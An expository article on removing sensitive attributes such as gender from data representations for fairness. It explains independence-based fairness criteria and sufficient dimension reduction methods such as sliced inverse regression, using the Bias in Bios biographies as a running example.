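# Sufficient dimension reduction for removing sensitive attributes from data representations

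## What it means to remove a sensitive attribute from a representation

Before a machine learning model can rank job candidates or classify a text, an earlier step has to turn each person, word or document into a vector of numbers, called its representation. Representations computed from real data usually carry information that should not influence a decision, such as a person's gender or race. One line of research on algorithmic fairness tries to remove that information before anyone trains a model on the vectors. Sufficient dimension reduction, a family of statistical methods that goes back to 1991, is one way to do this. It finds the few directions in the data that hold all the information about a chosen variable, such as gender, so that those directions can be deleted.

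A dataset of online biographies will serve as the example throughout. For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. Each biography states the person's occupation in its first sentence, and the task is to predict it from the remaining text. In one version, the researchers gave every word an embedding (a vector learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text) and averaged the embeddings in each biography. That average is the representation, X. Occupation is the target, Y, and gender is the sensitive attribute, Z. The researchers inferred gender from pronouns, so Z takes only two values here.

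The errors of such a classifier would matter if recruiters used it to search for candidates. With a simpler representation that records only which words occur, the classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it correctly identified.

### Why deleting the gender field fails

De-Arteaga and colleagues tried to remove gender from the input text by deleting first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". This narrowed the gaps between women and men and barely changed the occupation classifier's accuracy, but the gap stayed large for some occupations.

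To see how much information about gender remained in the scrubbed text, they trained a second classifier to predict gender from it. They used a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each of 21 occupations, so occupation gave no clue and guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was right 65.5% of the time with the word-occurrence representation and 68.2% with a neural network. The words the network weighted most heavily included "women", "husband" and "mother". The researchers judged it infeasible to delete every word that had some correlation with gender, because there were so many.

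Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such substitutes "redundant encodings". They need not be as obvious as "husband". Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the *Classification* chapter of their fairness textbook, note that many features slightly correlated with the attribute can together predict it well. For example, if a feature is normally distributed in both groups, with means a fifth of a standard deviation apart, the best guess of gender from that feature alone is right 54% of the time. With a hundred independent features of this kind, the best guess is right 84% of the time. No single feature accounts for that accuracy, so the whole vector has to be changed.

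### Independence and conditional independence

The vector contains nothing about gender if the two are independent. Two random variables X and Z are independent when knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other: P(X = x | Z = z) = P(X = x) for all values x and z. They are conditionally independent given a third variable Y when the same holds among cases that share a value of Y: P(X = x | Y = y, Z = z) = P(X = x | Y = y). Neither property implies the other.

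The table below illustrates both with invented counts. It covers 100 biographies of women and 100 of men, all surgeons or nurses, and gives the number that contain the word "theatre" and the number that contain "clinic".

| Group | Biographies | With "theatre" | With "clinic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female surgeons | 20 | 15 (75%) | 18 (90%) |
| Male surgeons | 80 | 60 (75%) | 48 (60%) |
| Female nurses | 80 | 20 (25%) | 32 (40%) |
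| Male nurses | 20 | 5 (25%) | 2 (10%) |
| All women | 100 | 35 (35%) | 50 (50%) |
| All men | 100 | 65 (65%) | 50 (50%) |

"Theatre" is conditionally independent of gender given occupation, because among surgeons, women and men use the word at the same rate, and the same is true among nurses. It is not independent of gender overall, because more of the men are surgeons, and surgeons and nurses use the word at different rates. "Clinic" is independent of gender overall, since half of each gender uses it, but not conditionally independent given occupation, since within each occupation it is much more common among women.

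For a vector, independence has to hold for all coordinates jointly. Suppose two coordinates are each a fair coin flip for both women and men, but they always agree for women and always disagree for men. Neither coordinate alone helps predict gender, but the two together determine it.

### Demographic parity and equalized odds

When applied to a model's prediction Ŷ, the two properties become the two most important fairness criteria in this literature. Demographic parity means that Ŷ is independent of Z. In the biographies, the classifier would label the same share of women and men as surgeons. Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, means that Ŷ is independent of Z given the true Y. With two occupations, this means that both genders have the same true positive rate (the share of actual surgeons labelled as surgeons) and the same false positive rate (the share of nurses labelled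 as surgeons).

Hardt and colleagues made two criticisms of demographic parity, both of which they credit to earlier work by Dwork and others. An employer can satisfy it by choosing carefully among men and carelessly among women, as long as it selects the same proportion of each. Demographic parity also rules out the perfect predictor Ŷ = Y whenever the target depends on the attribute, while equalized odds always permits it. But equalized odds treats the recorded target as correct, and Barocas and colleagues concede that it doesn't help where the target itself reflects past injustice.

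Making a representation independent of Z ensures demographic parity for every predictor built on it, so there is no need to constrain each predictor directly. Let X̃ be a transformed representation that is independent of Z, and let f be any function that turns X̃ into a prediction. Then f(X̃) = 1 exactly when X̃ falls in the set of vectors to which f assigns a 1. Because X̃ is independent of Z, it falls in that set with the same probability for women and men. So f(X̃) satisfies demographic parity, whether f is a linear rule or a deep network, and even if f was designed without considering fairness. *Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Kong and Jiang, 2025) uses the same step to show that if X̃ is independent of Z given Y, every prediction from X̃ satisfies equalized odds.

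The argument holds only if the representation is exactly independent of Z and f has no other access to Z. It fails, for example, if f uses a different cut-off for each gender. A particular classifier's failure to recover Z is not enough to show independence, because another classifier might succeed. Researchers call any such recovery leakage.

### Why no useful predictor satisfies both

One might hope for a representation that delivers both criteria. For a binary target that depends on Z this is impossible unless the predictions are worthless, and the proof takes a few lines. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give a version that starts from equalized odds. Write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, which are then the same in both groups, and p₀ and p₁ for the base rates, the share of each group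 whose actual outcome is positive, whatever the model predicts (here, the share who really are surgeons). The share of group z that receives a positive prediction is

q_z = p_z · TPR + (1 − p_z) · FPR.

Demographic parity means q₀ = q₁. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

(p₀ − p₁)(TPR − FPR) = 0.

A classifier with equalized odds selects both groups at the same rate only if their base rates are equal or TPR = FPR. If TPR = FPR, the model labels nurses as surgeons as often as it labels surgeons as surgeons. In the table, a crude classifier that predicts "surgeon" whenever it finds "theatre" has equalized odds, with a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 25%. The base rates are 80% and 20%, so the selection rates are 65% and 35%, a gap of (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.3.

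The conflict can also appear as unequal error rates. Bargh and colleagues imagine a bank that preselects 30% of mortgage applicants in each of two age groups, including 70% of those in each group who would repay on time. If a third of the older group and a tenth of the younger group would repay on time, the false positive rate must be 10% for the older group and about 26% for the younger group.

The result holds when the target has two values but, as Barocas and colleagues note, fails when it has more. Suppose 30% of women and 30% of men are professors, while nurses are mostly women and surgeons mostly men. A classifier that only distinguishes professors from everyone else can satisfy both criteria and still be informative. The full biography data has 28 occupations, so it could also allow an informative classifier that satisfies both.

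*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the binary result from predictions to learned features. When base rates differ, features that are independent of group both overall and within each outcome class carry no predictive signal. The theorem needs both independence conditions, although the abstract reads as though removing group information always destroys the signal. In the table, "clinic" is independent of gender but still helps predict occupation, since it occurs in 66 of 100 surgeons' biographies and 34 of 100 nurses'.

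Demographic parity alone rules out a perfectly accurate predictor when base rates differ, as Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023) observe in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*. In the table, if a share q of each gender gets the label "surgeon", at least |q − 0.2| of the women and |0.8 − q| of the men get a wrong label. With groups of equal size, that is at least 30% of everyone, however good the data.

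### Directions, projections and covariance

Most of the methods in this field change X by linear geometry, which can be pictured in two dimensions. Each biography is a dot on a sheet of paper, with the average biography at the centre. A straight line through the centre is a one-dimensional subspace; in higher dimensions, planes and their larger analogues through the centre are subspaces too. Projecting a dot onto the line moves it perpendicularly until it reaches the line. If g is a vector of length one along the line, the projection of a dot x is (x · g)g, where x · g is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The remainder, x − (x · g)g, lies in the orthogonal complement, the line through the centre at right angles to g. Removing the direction g means keeping only this remainder.

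Now let g be horizontal, and suppose that once a dot's horizontal position is known, its vertical position gives no further information about gender. Removing g projects every dot onto the vertical axis. Whether this also removes gender depends on the shape of the cloud. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations from their means, and when it is positive the dots form an ellipse that rises to the right. Suppose both coordinates have variance one, their covariance is 0.8, and the average vertical position at each horizontal position is 0.8 times that position. If men are half a unit to the right on average, they are also 0.4 units higher on average, and this vertical difference remains after the projection.

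The solution is to keep the vertical position minus 0.8 times the horizontal instead, because this coordinate has zero covariance with the horizontal. Two such directions are covariance-orthogonal, though they do not meet at a right angle on the page. Whitening also works. It is a linear rescaling that turns the ellipse into a round cloud whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one, so any two directions at right angles are also uncorrelated.

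Zero covariance is weaker than independence. Kleindessner and colleagues show that a projection has zero covariance with a two-valued Z exactly when the two groups have the same mean after projection. If the projection puts all the men at 0, half the women at −1 and the other half at +1, the means are equal, but the distance from zero still reveals everyone's gender. Zero covariance and independence are equivalent when each group follows a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance matrix.

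### Removing one direction from word embeddings

In the best-known early attempt at such a removal, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied embeddings of single words with 300 coordinates, trained on Google News articles. They subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and projected the names of occupations onto the difference. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest towards "she", and "maestro" and "skipper" lay furthest towards "he".

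The researchers estimated a gender direction from ten word pairs, including she–he, woman–man and daughter–son, because a word like "man" has several senses and any one pair is noisy. People often describe the method as deleting the he-minus-she direction, but that is the difference for only one of the pairs. The researchers computed the difference vector for each pair and used the first principal component, g, which is the single direction along which those differences vary most. For every word that is not gendered by definition, they subtracted the word vector's projection onto g, giving w − (w · g)g, and rescaled the result to length one. They then adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word was equally close to both.

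The removal worked by the paper's own measures. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 she–he analogies from the original embedding to be stereotypes, compared with 6% after the removal. Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by less than half a point.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, then tested whether the debiased vectors still revealed each word's original lean. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest lean, half in each direction, and trained a nonlinear classifier on the debiased vectors of 1,000 of them. It correctly predicted the original lean of 88.9% of the other 4,000, compared with 98.3% before debiasing. When they sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without using labels, the clusters matched the original lean for 92.5% of the words. They attribute this to most words keeping their distances from one another, so "nurse"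 is no longer nearer to "she" than to "he" but is still near "receptionist" and "caregiver".

These were the most extreme words in the vocabulary, and the figures would presumably be lower for ordinary ones. Still, the classifier used the remaining 299 dimensions to recover each word's lean, meaning its position along he-minus-she, which is very nearly the coordinate that the method had deleted. This is what one would expect from the tilted ellipse. Bolukbasi and colleagues had proved that neutral words end up equally distant from both members of a pair, but this does not limit what a classifier can learn.

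Three questions remain: which directions to remove, what removing them guarantees about predictors trained afterwards, and how much accuracy is lost. Ten hand-picked word pairs are a weak basis for choosing the directions. Sufficient dimension reduction instead defines them as the smallest subspace for which the projection of X keeps all of X's information about Z. This subspace can be estimated from data, and sliced inverse regression was the first method for doing so.

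## Estimating the subspace that carries a response, 1991 to 2018

Statisticians developed sufficient dimension reduction for regression, where the aim is to keep the directions that matter for a response. The same methods can find the directions to delete when removing a sensitive attribute. In this section, R is the variable of interest, such as occupation or gender, and p is the number of coordinates of X.

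### The central subspace

The columns of a p × d matrix B are d directions, and the d numbers BᵀX are the coordinates of X along them. If R is independent of X given BᵀX, the columns span a dimension reduction subspace. Equivalently, R = f(BᵀX, ε), where f can be any function and ε is noise independent of X. Only the subspace can be estimated, not the individual columns, because a change in f can offset any change of coordinates within the subspace.

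At least one dimension reduction subspace always exists, since the whole space qualifies. The central subspace is the intersection of all dimension reduction subspaces, provided that this intersection is itself one. When it exists, the central subspace is the unique smallest dimension reduction subspace.

This condition sometimes fails. Suppose X lies on the unit circle, and R is X₁² plus independent noise. On the circle X₂² = 1 − X₁², so either coordinate alone contains all of X's information about R. The horizontal and vertical axes are therefore both dimension reduction subspaces, but they intersect only at the origin, which carries no information about R.

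The central subspace exists if X has a density that is positive on a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) and zero elsewhere. *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (2015) restates this condition, which is due to the statistician Dennis Cook. A similar result covers discrete X. Most work treats such conditions as mild, and *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* (2025), for example, assumes existence throughout.

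An exception arises in practice when the coordinates of X are proportions that sum to one, such as the shares of different topics in a text. Adding the same constant to every entry of a direction b then only shifts bᵀX by that constant. Many different subspaces are therefore equally informative, and *Geometry-preserving and interpretable dimension reduction for compositional data* (2025) proves that their intersection is always zero. Dropping one of the proportions, which the others determine, removes this ambiguity.

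### Sliced inverse regression

Estimating how R depends on 300 coordinates at once is hard, because even a large sample leaves most of a 300-dimensional space empty. Li (1991), in *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, reversed the regression. Instead of asking how R varies with X, sliced inverse regression (SIR) asks how the average of X varies with R, which can be estimated one coordinate at a time. The method has five steps:

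1. Whiten X by computing U = Σ^(−1/2)(X − μ), where μ is the mean of X and Σ is its covariance matrix.
2. Divide the observations into H slices by their value of R. For a numerical response, Li preferred slices with roughly equal numbers of observations. For a categorical one, each category is a slice.
3. Compute the average of U within each slice, m₁, …, m_H.
4. Form the matrix V = p₁m₁m₁ᵀ + … + p_H m_H m_Hᵀ, where p_h is the share of observations in slice h. Take the d eigenvectors of V with the largest eigenvalues. These are the directions along which the slice means vary most.
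5. Transform each eigenvector η back to the original scale as β = Σ^(−1/2)η. This is the right transformation because ηᵀU equals βᵀ(X − μ), so η and β describe the same coordinate.

With two categories, the only direction to find is Σ^(−1) times the difference between the two group means. In the tilted ellipse of the previous section, only the horizontal position carried information about gender, but men were on average 0.5 units further right and 0.4 units higher, so the plain difference in means points up and to the right. Multiplying by Σ^(−1) corrects this, giving the horizontal vector (0.5, 0).

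Li tested the method on simulated data with ten predictors. In one model, the response was X₁(X₁ + X₂ + 1) plus noise, so the central subspace was the plane of the first two coordinates. Li used 400 observations and ten slices, and measured accuracy by the squared correlation between each estimated coordinate and the best matching combination of the true ones. At the lower noise level, this averaged 0.92 for the first estimated direction and 0.80 for the second. Doubling the noise lowered these averages to 0.89 and 0.55.

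Using five or twenty slices instead of ten made little difference. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Slicing-Free Inverse Regression in High-Dimensional Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, are more concerned about this choice for high-dimensional data and propose a method with the same target that needs no slices. A categorical attribute such as gender doesn't require choosing a number of slices.

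### The linearity condition

Li proved that slice means lie in the central subspace if the linearity condition holds. This condition requires the expected value of X, given its projection on the central subspace, to be a linear function of that projection.

A short proof follows the one that Cook and Weisberg (1991) gave in a published comment on Li's paper. Let P be the projection onto the central subspace for the whitened vector U, and let Q = I − P, so that U = PU + QU. Under the linearity condition, E(QU | PU) is a linear function of PU. But whitening has made QU and PU uncorrelated, so this linear function must be zero, which leaves E(U | PU) = PU. Then

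E(U | R) = E[E(U | PU, R) | R] = E[E(U | PU) | R] = E(PU | R) = P E(U | R).

The first equality takes the average in two stages. The second holds because R and U are independent given PU, and the third uses the linearity condition. E(U | R) therefore equals its own projection and so lies in the subspace. A slice mean is an average of such vectors, so it lies there too.

Cook and Weisberg also showed that SIR can return too many directions when the condition fails. Let X₁ be standard normal, let X₂ be X₁² plus a little independent noise, and let R = X₁. The central subspace is the first axis. But because X₂ depends on X₁, the average of X₂ also changes from slice to slice, and SIR returns two directions of roughly equal importance.

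With a two-valued response, SIR can return a single direction that is wrong. If X is the same as before and R is 1 when X₁ exceeds 1, the group with R = 1 has a higher average on both coordinates. As the noise in X₂ shrinks, the angle between SIR's direction and the correct one in the whitened space approaches 35 degrees.

The proof needs the linearity condition to hold only for the central subspace. If it had to hold for every possible subspace, the distribution of X would have to be elliptical, meaning that its contours of equal density are ellipses or their higher-dimensional analogues, as with a Gaussian. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding* (2021), a tutorial, describes the condition as equivalent to an elliptical distribution, which is too strong. Suppose women's and men's vectors each follow a Gaussian distribution, with different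 means and the same covariance matrix. The combined distribution has two centres and is not elliptical, but the condition holds exactly for gender, and SIR finds the correct direction.

A more general defence uses a 1984 result of Diaconis and Freedman, that most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look approximately normal. Li cites later work that uses this result to argue that the condition holds approximately for most directions. The defence is only partial, because the result concerns directions picked at random, and the direction along which women's and men's biographies differ most is not random.

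*A selective review of sufficient dimension reduction for multivariate response regression* (Dong, Soale and Power, 2022) describes methods that estimate the function f together with the subspace. These methods need no linearity condition but take much more computation. New methods based on inverse regression still rely on the condition, as *Sufficient Dimension Reduction via Inverse Conditional Mean or Variance Independence* (2026) illustrates.

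### Two examples, and what SIR misses

Let X be standard normal in two dimensions, so it is already white and satisfies the linearity condition. Let R be 1 when X₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. The average of a standard normal variable over its positive half is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The slice means are therefore (0.80, 0) and (−0.80, 0), and each slice holds half the data. The matrix V has 0.64 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. SIR returns its leading eigenvector, (1, 0), which spans the central subspace.

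Now let R be 1 when the absolute value of X₁ exceeds 0.674, which again happens half the time. The central subspace is the same as before, since X₁ determines R and X₂ is irrelevant. But the observations with R = 1 and those with R = 0 are both spread symmetrically around zero, so both groups have mean zero. V is therefore zero, and SIR cannot find the subspace even with unlimited data.

The linearity condition also holds in this example. It ensures that the slice means lie inside the central subspace, but not that they span it. The further requirement that they span it is called the coverage condition. Li pointed out that coverage fails whenever the response depends symmetrically on a symmetric coordinate, and suggested examining the variance of X within slices as well as the mean.

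### Sliced average variance estimation

Cook and Weisberg turned this idea into a method in the same comment. Sliced average variance estimation (SAVE) whitens X and slices the response as SIR does, but then computes the covariance matrix of U within each slice. If R had nothing to do with X, each of these matrices would be the identity matrix I. SAVE therefore takes the leading eigenvectors of

p₁(I − Var₁)² + … + p_H(I − Var_H)²,

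where Var_h is the covariance matrix of U in slice h.

In the second example, the variance of X₁ is about 1.86 among observations with R = 1 and 0.14 among the others. The variance of X₂ is 1 in both slices. The differences from the identity matrix are therefore −0.86 and 0.86 for X₁ and zero for X₂. Squaring keeps them from canceling, so the matrix has 0.74 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and SAVE finds the first axis.

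SAVE needs a second assumption in addition to linearity. Under the constant-variance condition, the covariance matrix of X, given its projection on the central subspace, is the same whatever the value of that projection. For the whitened vector this matrix has to be Q. The usual decomposition of a variance into the average variance within groups and the variance between their means then gives

Var(U | R) = Q + Var(PU | R),

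so that I − Var(U | R) = P − Var(PU | R). Every column of this matrix lies in the central subspace. Gaussian X satisfies both conditions. For other elliptical distributions, the variance in irrelevant directions can change from slice to slice, and Cook and Weisberg left open how to correct for this.

They compared the two methods on samples of 120 observations with two independent standard normal predictors. The response was (c + W)², where W is a standard normal combination of the predictors. The response is symmetric in W when c = 0 and becomes nearly linear in W as c grows. The table gives the angle between the estimated and true directions, from a single sample for each c.

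| c | SIR | SAVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8° | 0.7° |
| 0.25 | 13.0° | 1.8° |
| 1 | 4.2° | 1.3° |
| 4 | 0.2° | 0.7° |
| 100 | 0.03° | 0.3° |

A slight asymmetry was enough for SIR to start working. In a real dataset of 54 observations on cotton dye yield, where the response was strongly quadratic, SIR found no clear relationship, while SAVE recovered the quadratic trend.

With only two predictors, however, SAVE has little to estimate. In 300 dimensions, it has to estimate a covariance matrix with 45,150 distinct entries for each slice, while SIR estimates a mean with 300. *Inverse regression for ridge recovery* (2017) reports that SAVE does worse than SIR when there are few observations, and repeats earlier advice to try both.

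### Directional regression

Li and Wang (2007), in *On Directional Regression for Dimension Reduction*, combined the two kinds of information in one method. (This is Bing Li; the author of SIR is Ker-Chau Li.) Directional regression looks at differences between pairs of observations. Draw two independent observations (U, R) and (Ũ, R̃). Along any direction that is irrelevant to the response, the expected squared difference between U and Ũ is 2, whatever the values of R and R̃, because each has variance one. Along a relevant direction it usually depends on them. So Li and Wang define

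A(R, R̃) = E[(U − Ũ)(U − Ũ)ᵀ | R, R̃]

and take the leading eigenvectors of E[(2I − A(R, R̃))²].

In the first example, the expected squared difference along X₁ is 0.73 between two observations with the same response and 3.27 between two with different responses. In the second example, it is 0.29 when both observations have R = 0, 3.71 when both have R = 1, and exactly 2 when their values of R differ. Both examples show clear departures from 2 along X₁ and none along X₂, so the method finds the first axis each time. The matrix can be rewritten in terms of the means and covariance matrices of the slices, which avoids going through all the pairs.

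Directional regression requires the same linearity and constant-variance conditions as SAVE. Li and Wang proved that, under these conditions, it recovers the whole central subspace if, for every direction v in that subspace, the average of vᵀU or of (vᵀU)² varies with R. It would still miss a direction along which the response is related only to the skewness of X.

Li and Wang also proved that SAVE and directional regression span the same space when the distribution is known exactly. Earlier work had shown that SIR's space lies inside it. The advantage of directional regression over SAVE is therefore greater accuracy in finite samples, which Li and Wang's simulations support across a wide range of models.

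### Many categories and several responses

Whitened data have mean zero, so the weighted average of the slice means is zero and any one slice mean can be computed from the others. SIR can therefore find at most k − 1 directions for a response with k categories, which is one for a two-valued gender variable and 27 for the 28 occupations in the biographies. If women and men differed in their average along one direction and only in their spread along another, SIR would find only the first. SAVE and directional regression do not have this limit. For example, suppose R indicates whether a point of a three-dimensional Gaussian cloud lies far from the third axis. The variances along the first two coordinates both differ between the slices, so these methods recover both directions from two categories.

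Several responses at once, such as gender, age and income, raise a different problem. Slicing on all of them jointly quickly produces too many slices. As Dong and colleagues note, splitting each of q responses at its median gives 2^q cells, which is already 1,024 for ten responses. Pooled marginal slicing, which Aragon introduced in 1997, avoids this by slicing on one response at a time. It computes a SIR matrix M_i for each response R_i and takes the leading eigenvectors of the weighted sum

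w₁M₁ + … + w_qM_q.

The weights can all be equal, or each can be proportional to the largest eigenvalue of its matrix. The sum stays inside the joint central subspace because any direction that matters for one response also matters for the responses jointly.

But pooled marginal slicing can miss directions that affect only the joint distribution of the responses. Let R₁ be a fair coin flip independent of X, and let R₂ equal R₁ when X₁ is positive and differ from it otherwise. Each response alone is independent of X, so the method finds no directions, but the two together determine the sign of X₁. Similarly, two sensitive attributes could each be undetectable in a representation even though their combination is detectable.

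Projective resampling, introduced in 2008, fixes this. It draws many random weight vectors v, applies SIR or another method to the single response vᵀR each time, and averages the resulting matrices. In the coin example, almost any weighted sum of R₁ and R₂ takes four different values, one for each combination, and slicing on it reveals X₁. Dong and colleagues report that projective resampling recovers the whole joint subspace if the method applied to each weighted sum recovers the whole subspace for that sum. With a few categorical attributes, giving each combination of values its own slice also works, as long as no combination is too rare.

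### Choosing the number of directions

All these methods produce p eigenvectors, and the analyst has to decide how many to use. In theory, only d eigenvalues differ from zero, but random error makes the others positive in a finite sample.

Li proposed a sequence of tests. The statistic for testing whether K directions are enough is the average of the p − K smallest eigenvalues multiplied by n(p − K), where n is the sample size. If K is the true dimension and X is normal, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (p − K)(H − K − 1) degrees of freedom. One starts with K = 0 and increases K until the statistic is no longer surprisingly large. For two-valued gender, only K = 0 can be tested, because K = 1 leaves no degrees of freedom.

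Cook and Weisberg suspected this test would be sensitive to departures from normality. They suggested a permutation test instead, which shuffles the response many times, recomputes the eigenvalues each time and checks how often they are at least as large as the original ones.

The ladle estimator, from Luo and Li (2016), in *Combining eigenvalues and variation of eigenvectors for order determination*, adds information from the eigenvectors. Beyond the true dimension, all the eigenvalues are zero in theory, so nothing fixes the corresponding eigenvectors and they change greatly from one sample to another. The estimator measures this instability by the bootstrap, which means drawing new samples with replacement from the data:

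1. Compute the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … and the eigenvectors from the full sample.
2. Do the same for each bootstrap sample. For each k, compare the space spanned by the first k eigenvectors with the corresponding space from the full sample. The discrepancy runs from 0, for identical spaces, to 1. Let f(k) be its average over the bootstrap samples, with f(0) = 0.
3. Rescale f(k) by dividing it by one plus the sum of all the f values. Rescale λ_(k+1) in the same way.
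4. Choose the k that minimises the sum of the two rescaled quantities.

The next eigenvalue is still large when k is too small, and the eigenvectors are unstable when k is too large. The eigenvalue and the instability are both small at the true dimension, and plotting their sum against k gives a curve shaped like a ladle. When the number of coordinates, p, is more than ten, Luo and Li search only values of k up to p/log p, which is 52 for 300 coordinates. They proved that the estimator finds the correct rank as the sample grows while p stays fixed.

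It finds the rank of the matrix it receives, so testing SIR's eigenvalues cannot reveal a direction that SIR misses. In the second example above, the SIR matrix has rank zero, and even a perfect estimate of that rank would suggest that X contains no information about R.

### Convergence rates and high dimensions

With p fixed, SIR's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the sample size halves it. Li derived this from the fact that slice means, like any averages, converge at that rate. The rate holds even if the slices don't become finer as the sample grows. Directional regression's error shrinks at the same rate.

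Assuming a fixed p poorly describes modern representations, whose length may be comparable to the number of labelled examples. In *On consistency and sparsity for sliced inverse regression in high dimensions*, Lin, Zhao and Liu (2015) let p and n grow together and proved that SIR converges to the central subspace if p/n tends to zero. Their result holds for a fixed number of directions and under some conditions on the tails and smoothness of the distribution. Earlier results had required p to grow more slowly than √n.

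They also proved a converse. If p/n tends to a positive constant, the expected angle between the estimated and the true direction stays above some positive number however large the sample. They summarise the two results as "if and only if", but the proof of the converse covers only standard normal X and a response that depends on a single direction.

Extending the first example to p dimensions gives a rough estimate of SIR's error. If the covariance matrix is known, SIR uses the difference between two group means, each based on n/2 observations. The true difference has length 1.60 and lies along X₁. Each of the other p − 1 coordinates adds a random error with variance 4/n, so their combined squared length is about 4p/n. With 300 coordinates and 3,000 observations, the estimated direction is typically off by about 22 degrees. With 397,340 observations, the number of biographies in the dataset,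 it is off by about 2 degrees. A later section covers how much such errors affect leakage.

The strength of the relationship matters as much as the sample size. For X standard normal, Lin, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On the optimality of sliced inverse regression in high dimensions*, showed that the expected squared error of SIR's subspace is at most of order

d(p − d)/(nλ),

where λ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of E(X | R). In the first example λ is 0.64. If the means of two equally large groups differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation, λ is 0.01, and by this formula the same accuracy takes 64 times as many observations.

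When p exceeds n, further progress requires a structural assumption, usually sparsity, which means that only s of the p coordinates play any role in the central subspace. Lin, Zhao and Liu proposed a two-stage method that ranks the coordinates by how much their averages vary between slices, then applies SIR to the highest-ranked ones. Lin, Li and colleagues found that the best achievable error under sparsity is of order (ds + s log(ep/s))/(nλ) when d is bounded. With one direction and ten relevant coordinates out of 10,000, the numerator is about 89, compared with roughly 10,000 without sparsity. The two-stage method attains the best achievable rate for a single direction if s is small enough relative to p.

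Sparsity is a less natural assumption for text representations than for genetic data, for example. The individual coordinates of a word embedding have no meaning, so there is little reason to expect gender to involve only a few of them. Even with word counts, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that too many words were correlated with gender to delete them all.

Practitioners had long noticed that SIR often fails to recover the whole central subspace when it has more than about four dimensions, although in theory it converges for any fixed number. Huang, Tian and Lin (2023), in *On the Structural Dimension of Sliced Inverse Regression*, attribute this to the eigenvalue λ. They modelled the unknown function f as a random smooth function (a draw from a Gaussian process) and proved that λ then very probably shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions d increases. They also proved that when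 λ is small, no estimator can have a worst-case error below the order of dp/(nλ), so the number of observations needed typically grows exponentially with d. This analysis concerns numerical responses and does not carry over directly to categories. But the subspace for 28 occupations could have 27 dimensions or more, and most published simulations test no more than four.

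## Fair subspaces for kernel models, 2019 to 2020

In *Learning Fair Representations for Kernel Models*, Tan, Yeom and colleagues (2020) used the central subspace to decide which part of the data to discard, rather than which part to keep, as statisticians had done. They estimated the sensitive subspace, which is the central subspace for Z, and built a new representation from the part of the data that is covariance-orthogonal to it. The paper concerns kernel models, a family of nonlinear predictors, but its main proposition is easier to follow for ordinary vectors.

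### Keeping what is uncorrelated with the sensitive subspace

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of X, and let the columns of B span a subspace such that X is independent of Z given BᵀX. Let C be a matrix with BᵀΣC = 0. This product is the covariance between BᵀX and CᵀX, so every coordinate of CᵀX is uncorrelated with every coordinate of BᵀX. By Proposition 1 of the paper, Cov(CᵀX, Z) = 0 if X has an elliptical distribution and the averages involved are finite.

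The proof has two steps. For an elliptical distribution with mean μ, the average of some coordinates given others is linear:

E(CᵀX | BᵀX) = Cᵀμ + CᵀΣB(BᵀΣB)⁻¹Bᵀ(X − μ).

Because CᵀΣB = 0, the right-hand side is just the constant Cᵀμ. The second step splits the covariance into two parts:

Cov(CᵀX, Z) = E[Cov(CᵀX, Z | BᵀX)] + Cov(E[CᵀX | BᵀX], E[Z | BᵀX]).

The first part is zero because X and Z are independent given BᵀX, and the second is zero because a constant has zero covariance with any variable.

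The proof uses the elliptical distribution only to show that the conditional mean is linear, so the weaker linearity condition would be enough, and the proposition also covers the case of two Gaussian groups from the previous section.

When sliced inverse regression (SIR) supplies B and Z has two values, zero covariance requires no assumption about the distribution. SIR's direction is Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the two group means. A kept direction c must then satisfy δᵀc = 0, so both groups have the same mean along c. In the tilted ellipse from the first section, this again keeps the vertical position minus 0.8 times the horizontal. The claim that SIR's direction lies in the sensitive subspace still requires the distributional assumptions.

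Tan and colleagues go further and infer that the kept coordinates are independent of Z when the two are jointly normal, but joint normality is impossible when Z takes only two values. A later section covers their inference.

### Kernels and their function spaces

Linear directions can be an inefficient way to describe the information X contains about Z. Suppose Z depends only on the distance of X from the origin. Every direction then matters, so the sensitive subspace is the whole space, and removing it leaves nothing to predict occupation from. But the squared length of X is a single number that contains all the information about Z. Kernels make it possible to remove just this function instead of all the directions it involves.

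A kernel κ(x, x′) measures the similarity of two vectors. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2γ²)), equals 1 when the vectors coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth γ. Fixing the second argument at a training point x_j gives a function κ(·, x_j) shaped like a bump around x_j. Weighted sums of such bumps, together with their limits, make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The inner product of two bumps, ⟨κ(·, x), κ(·, x′)⟩, equals κ(x, x′), so f(x) = ⟨f, κ(·, x)⟩ for every function f in the space.

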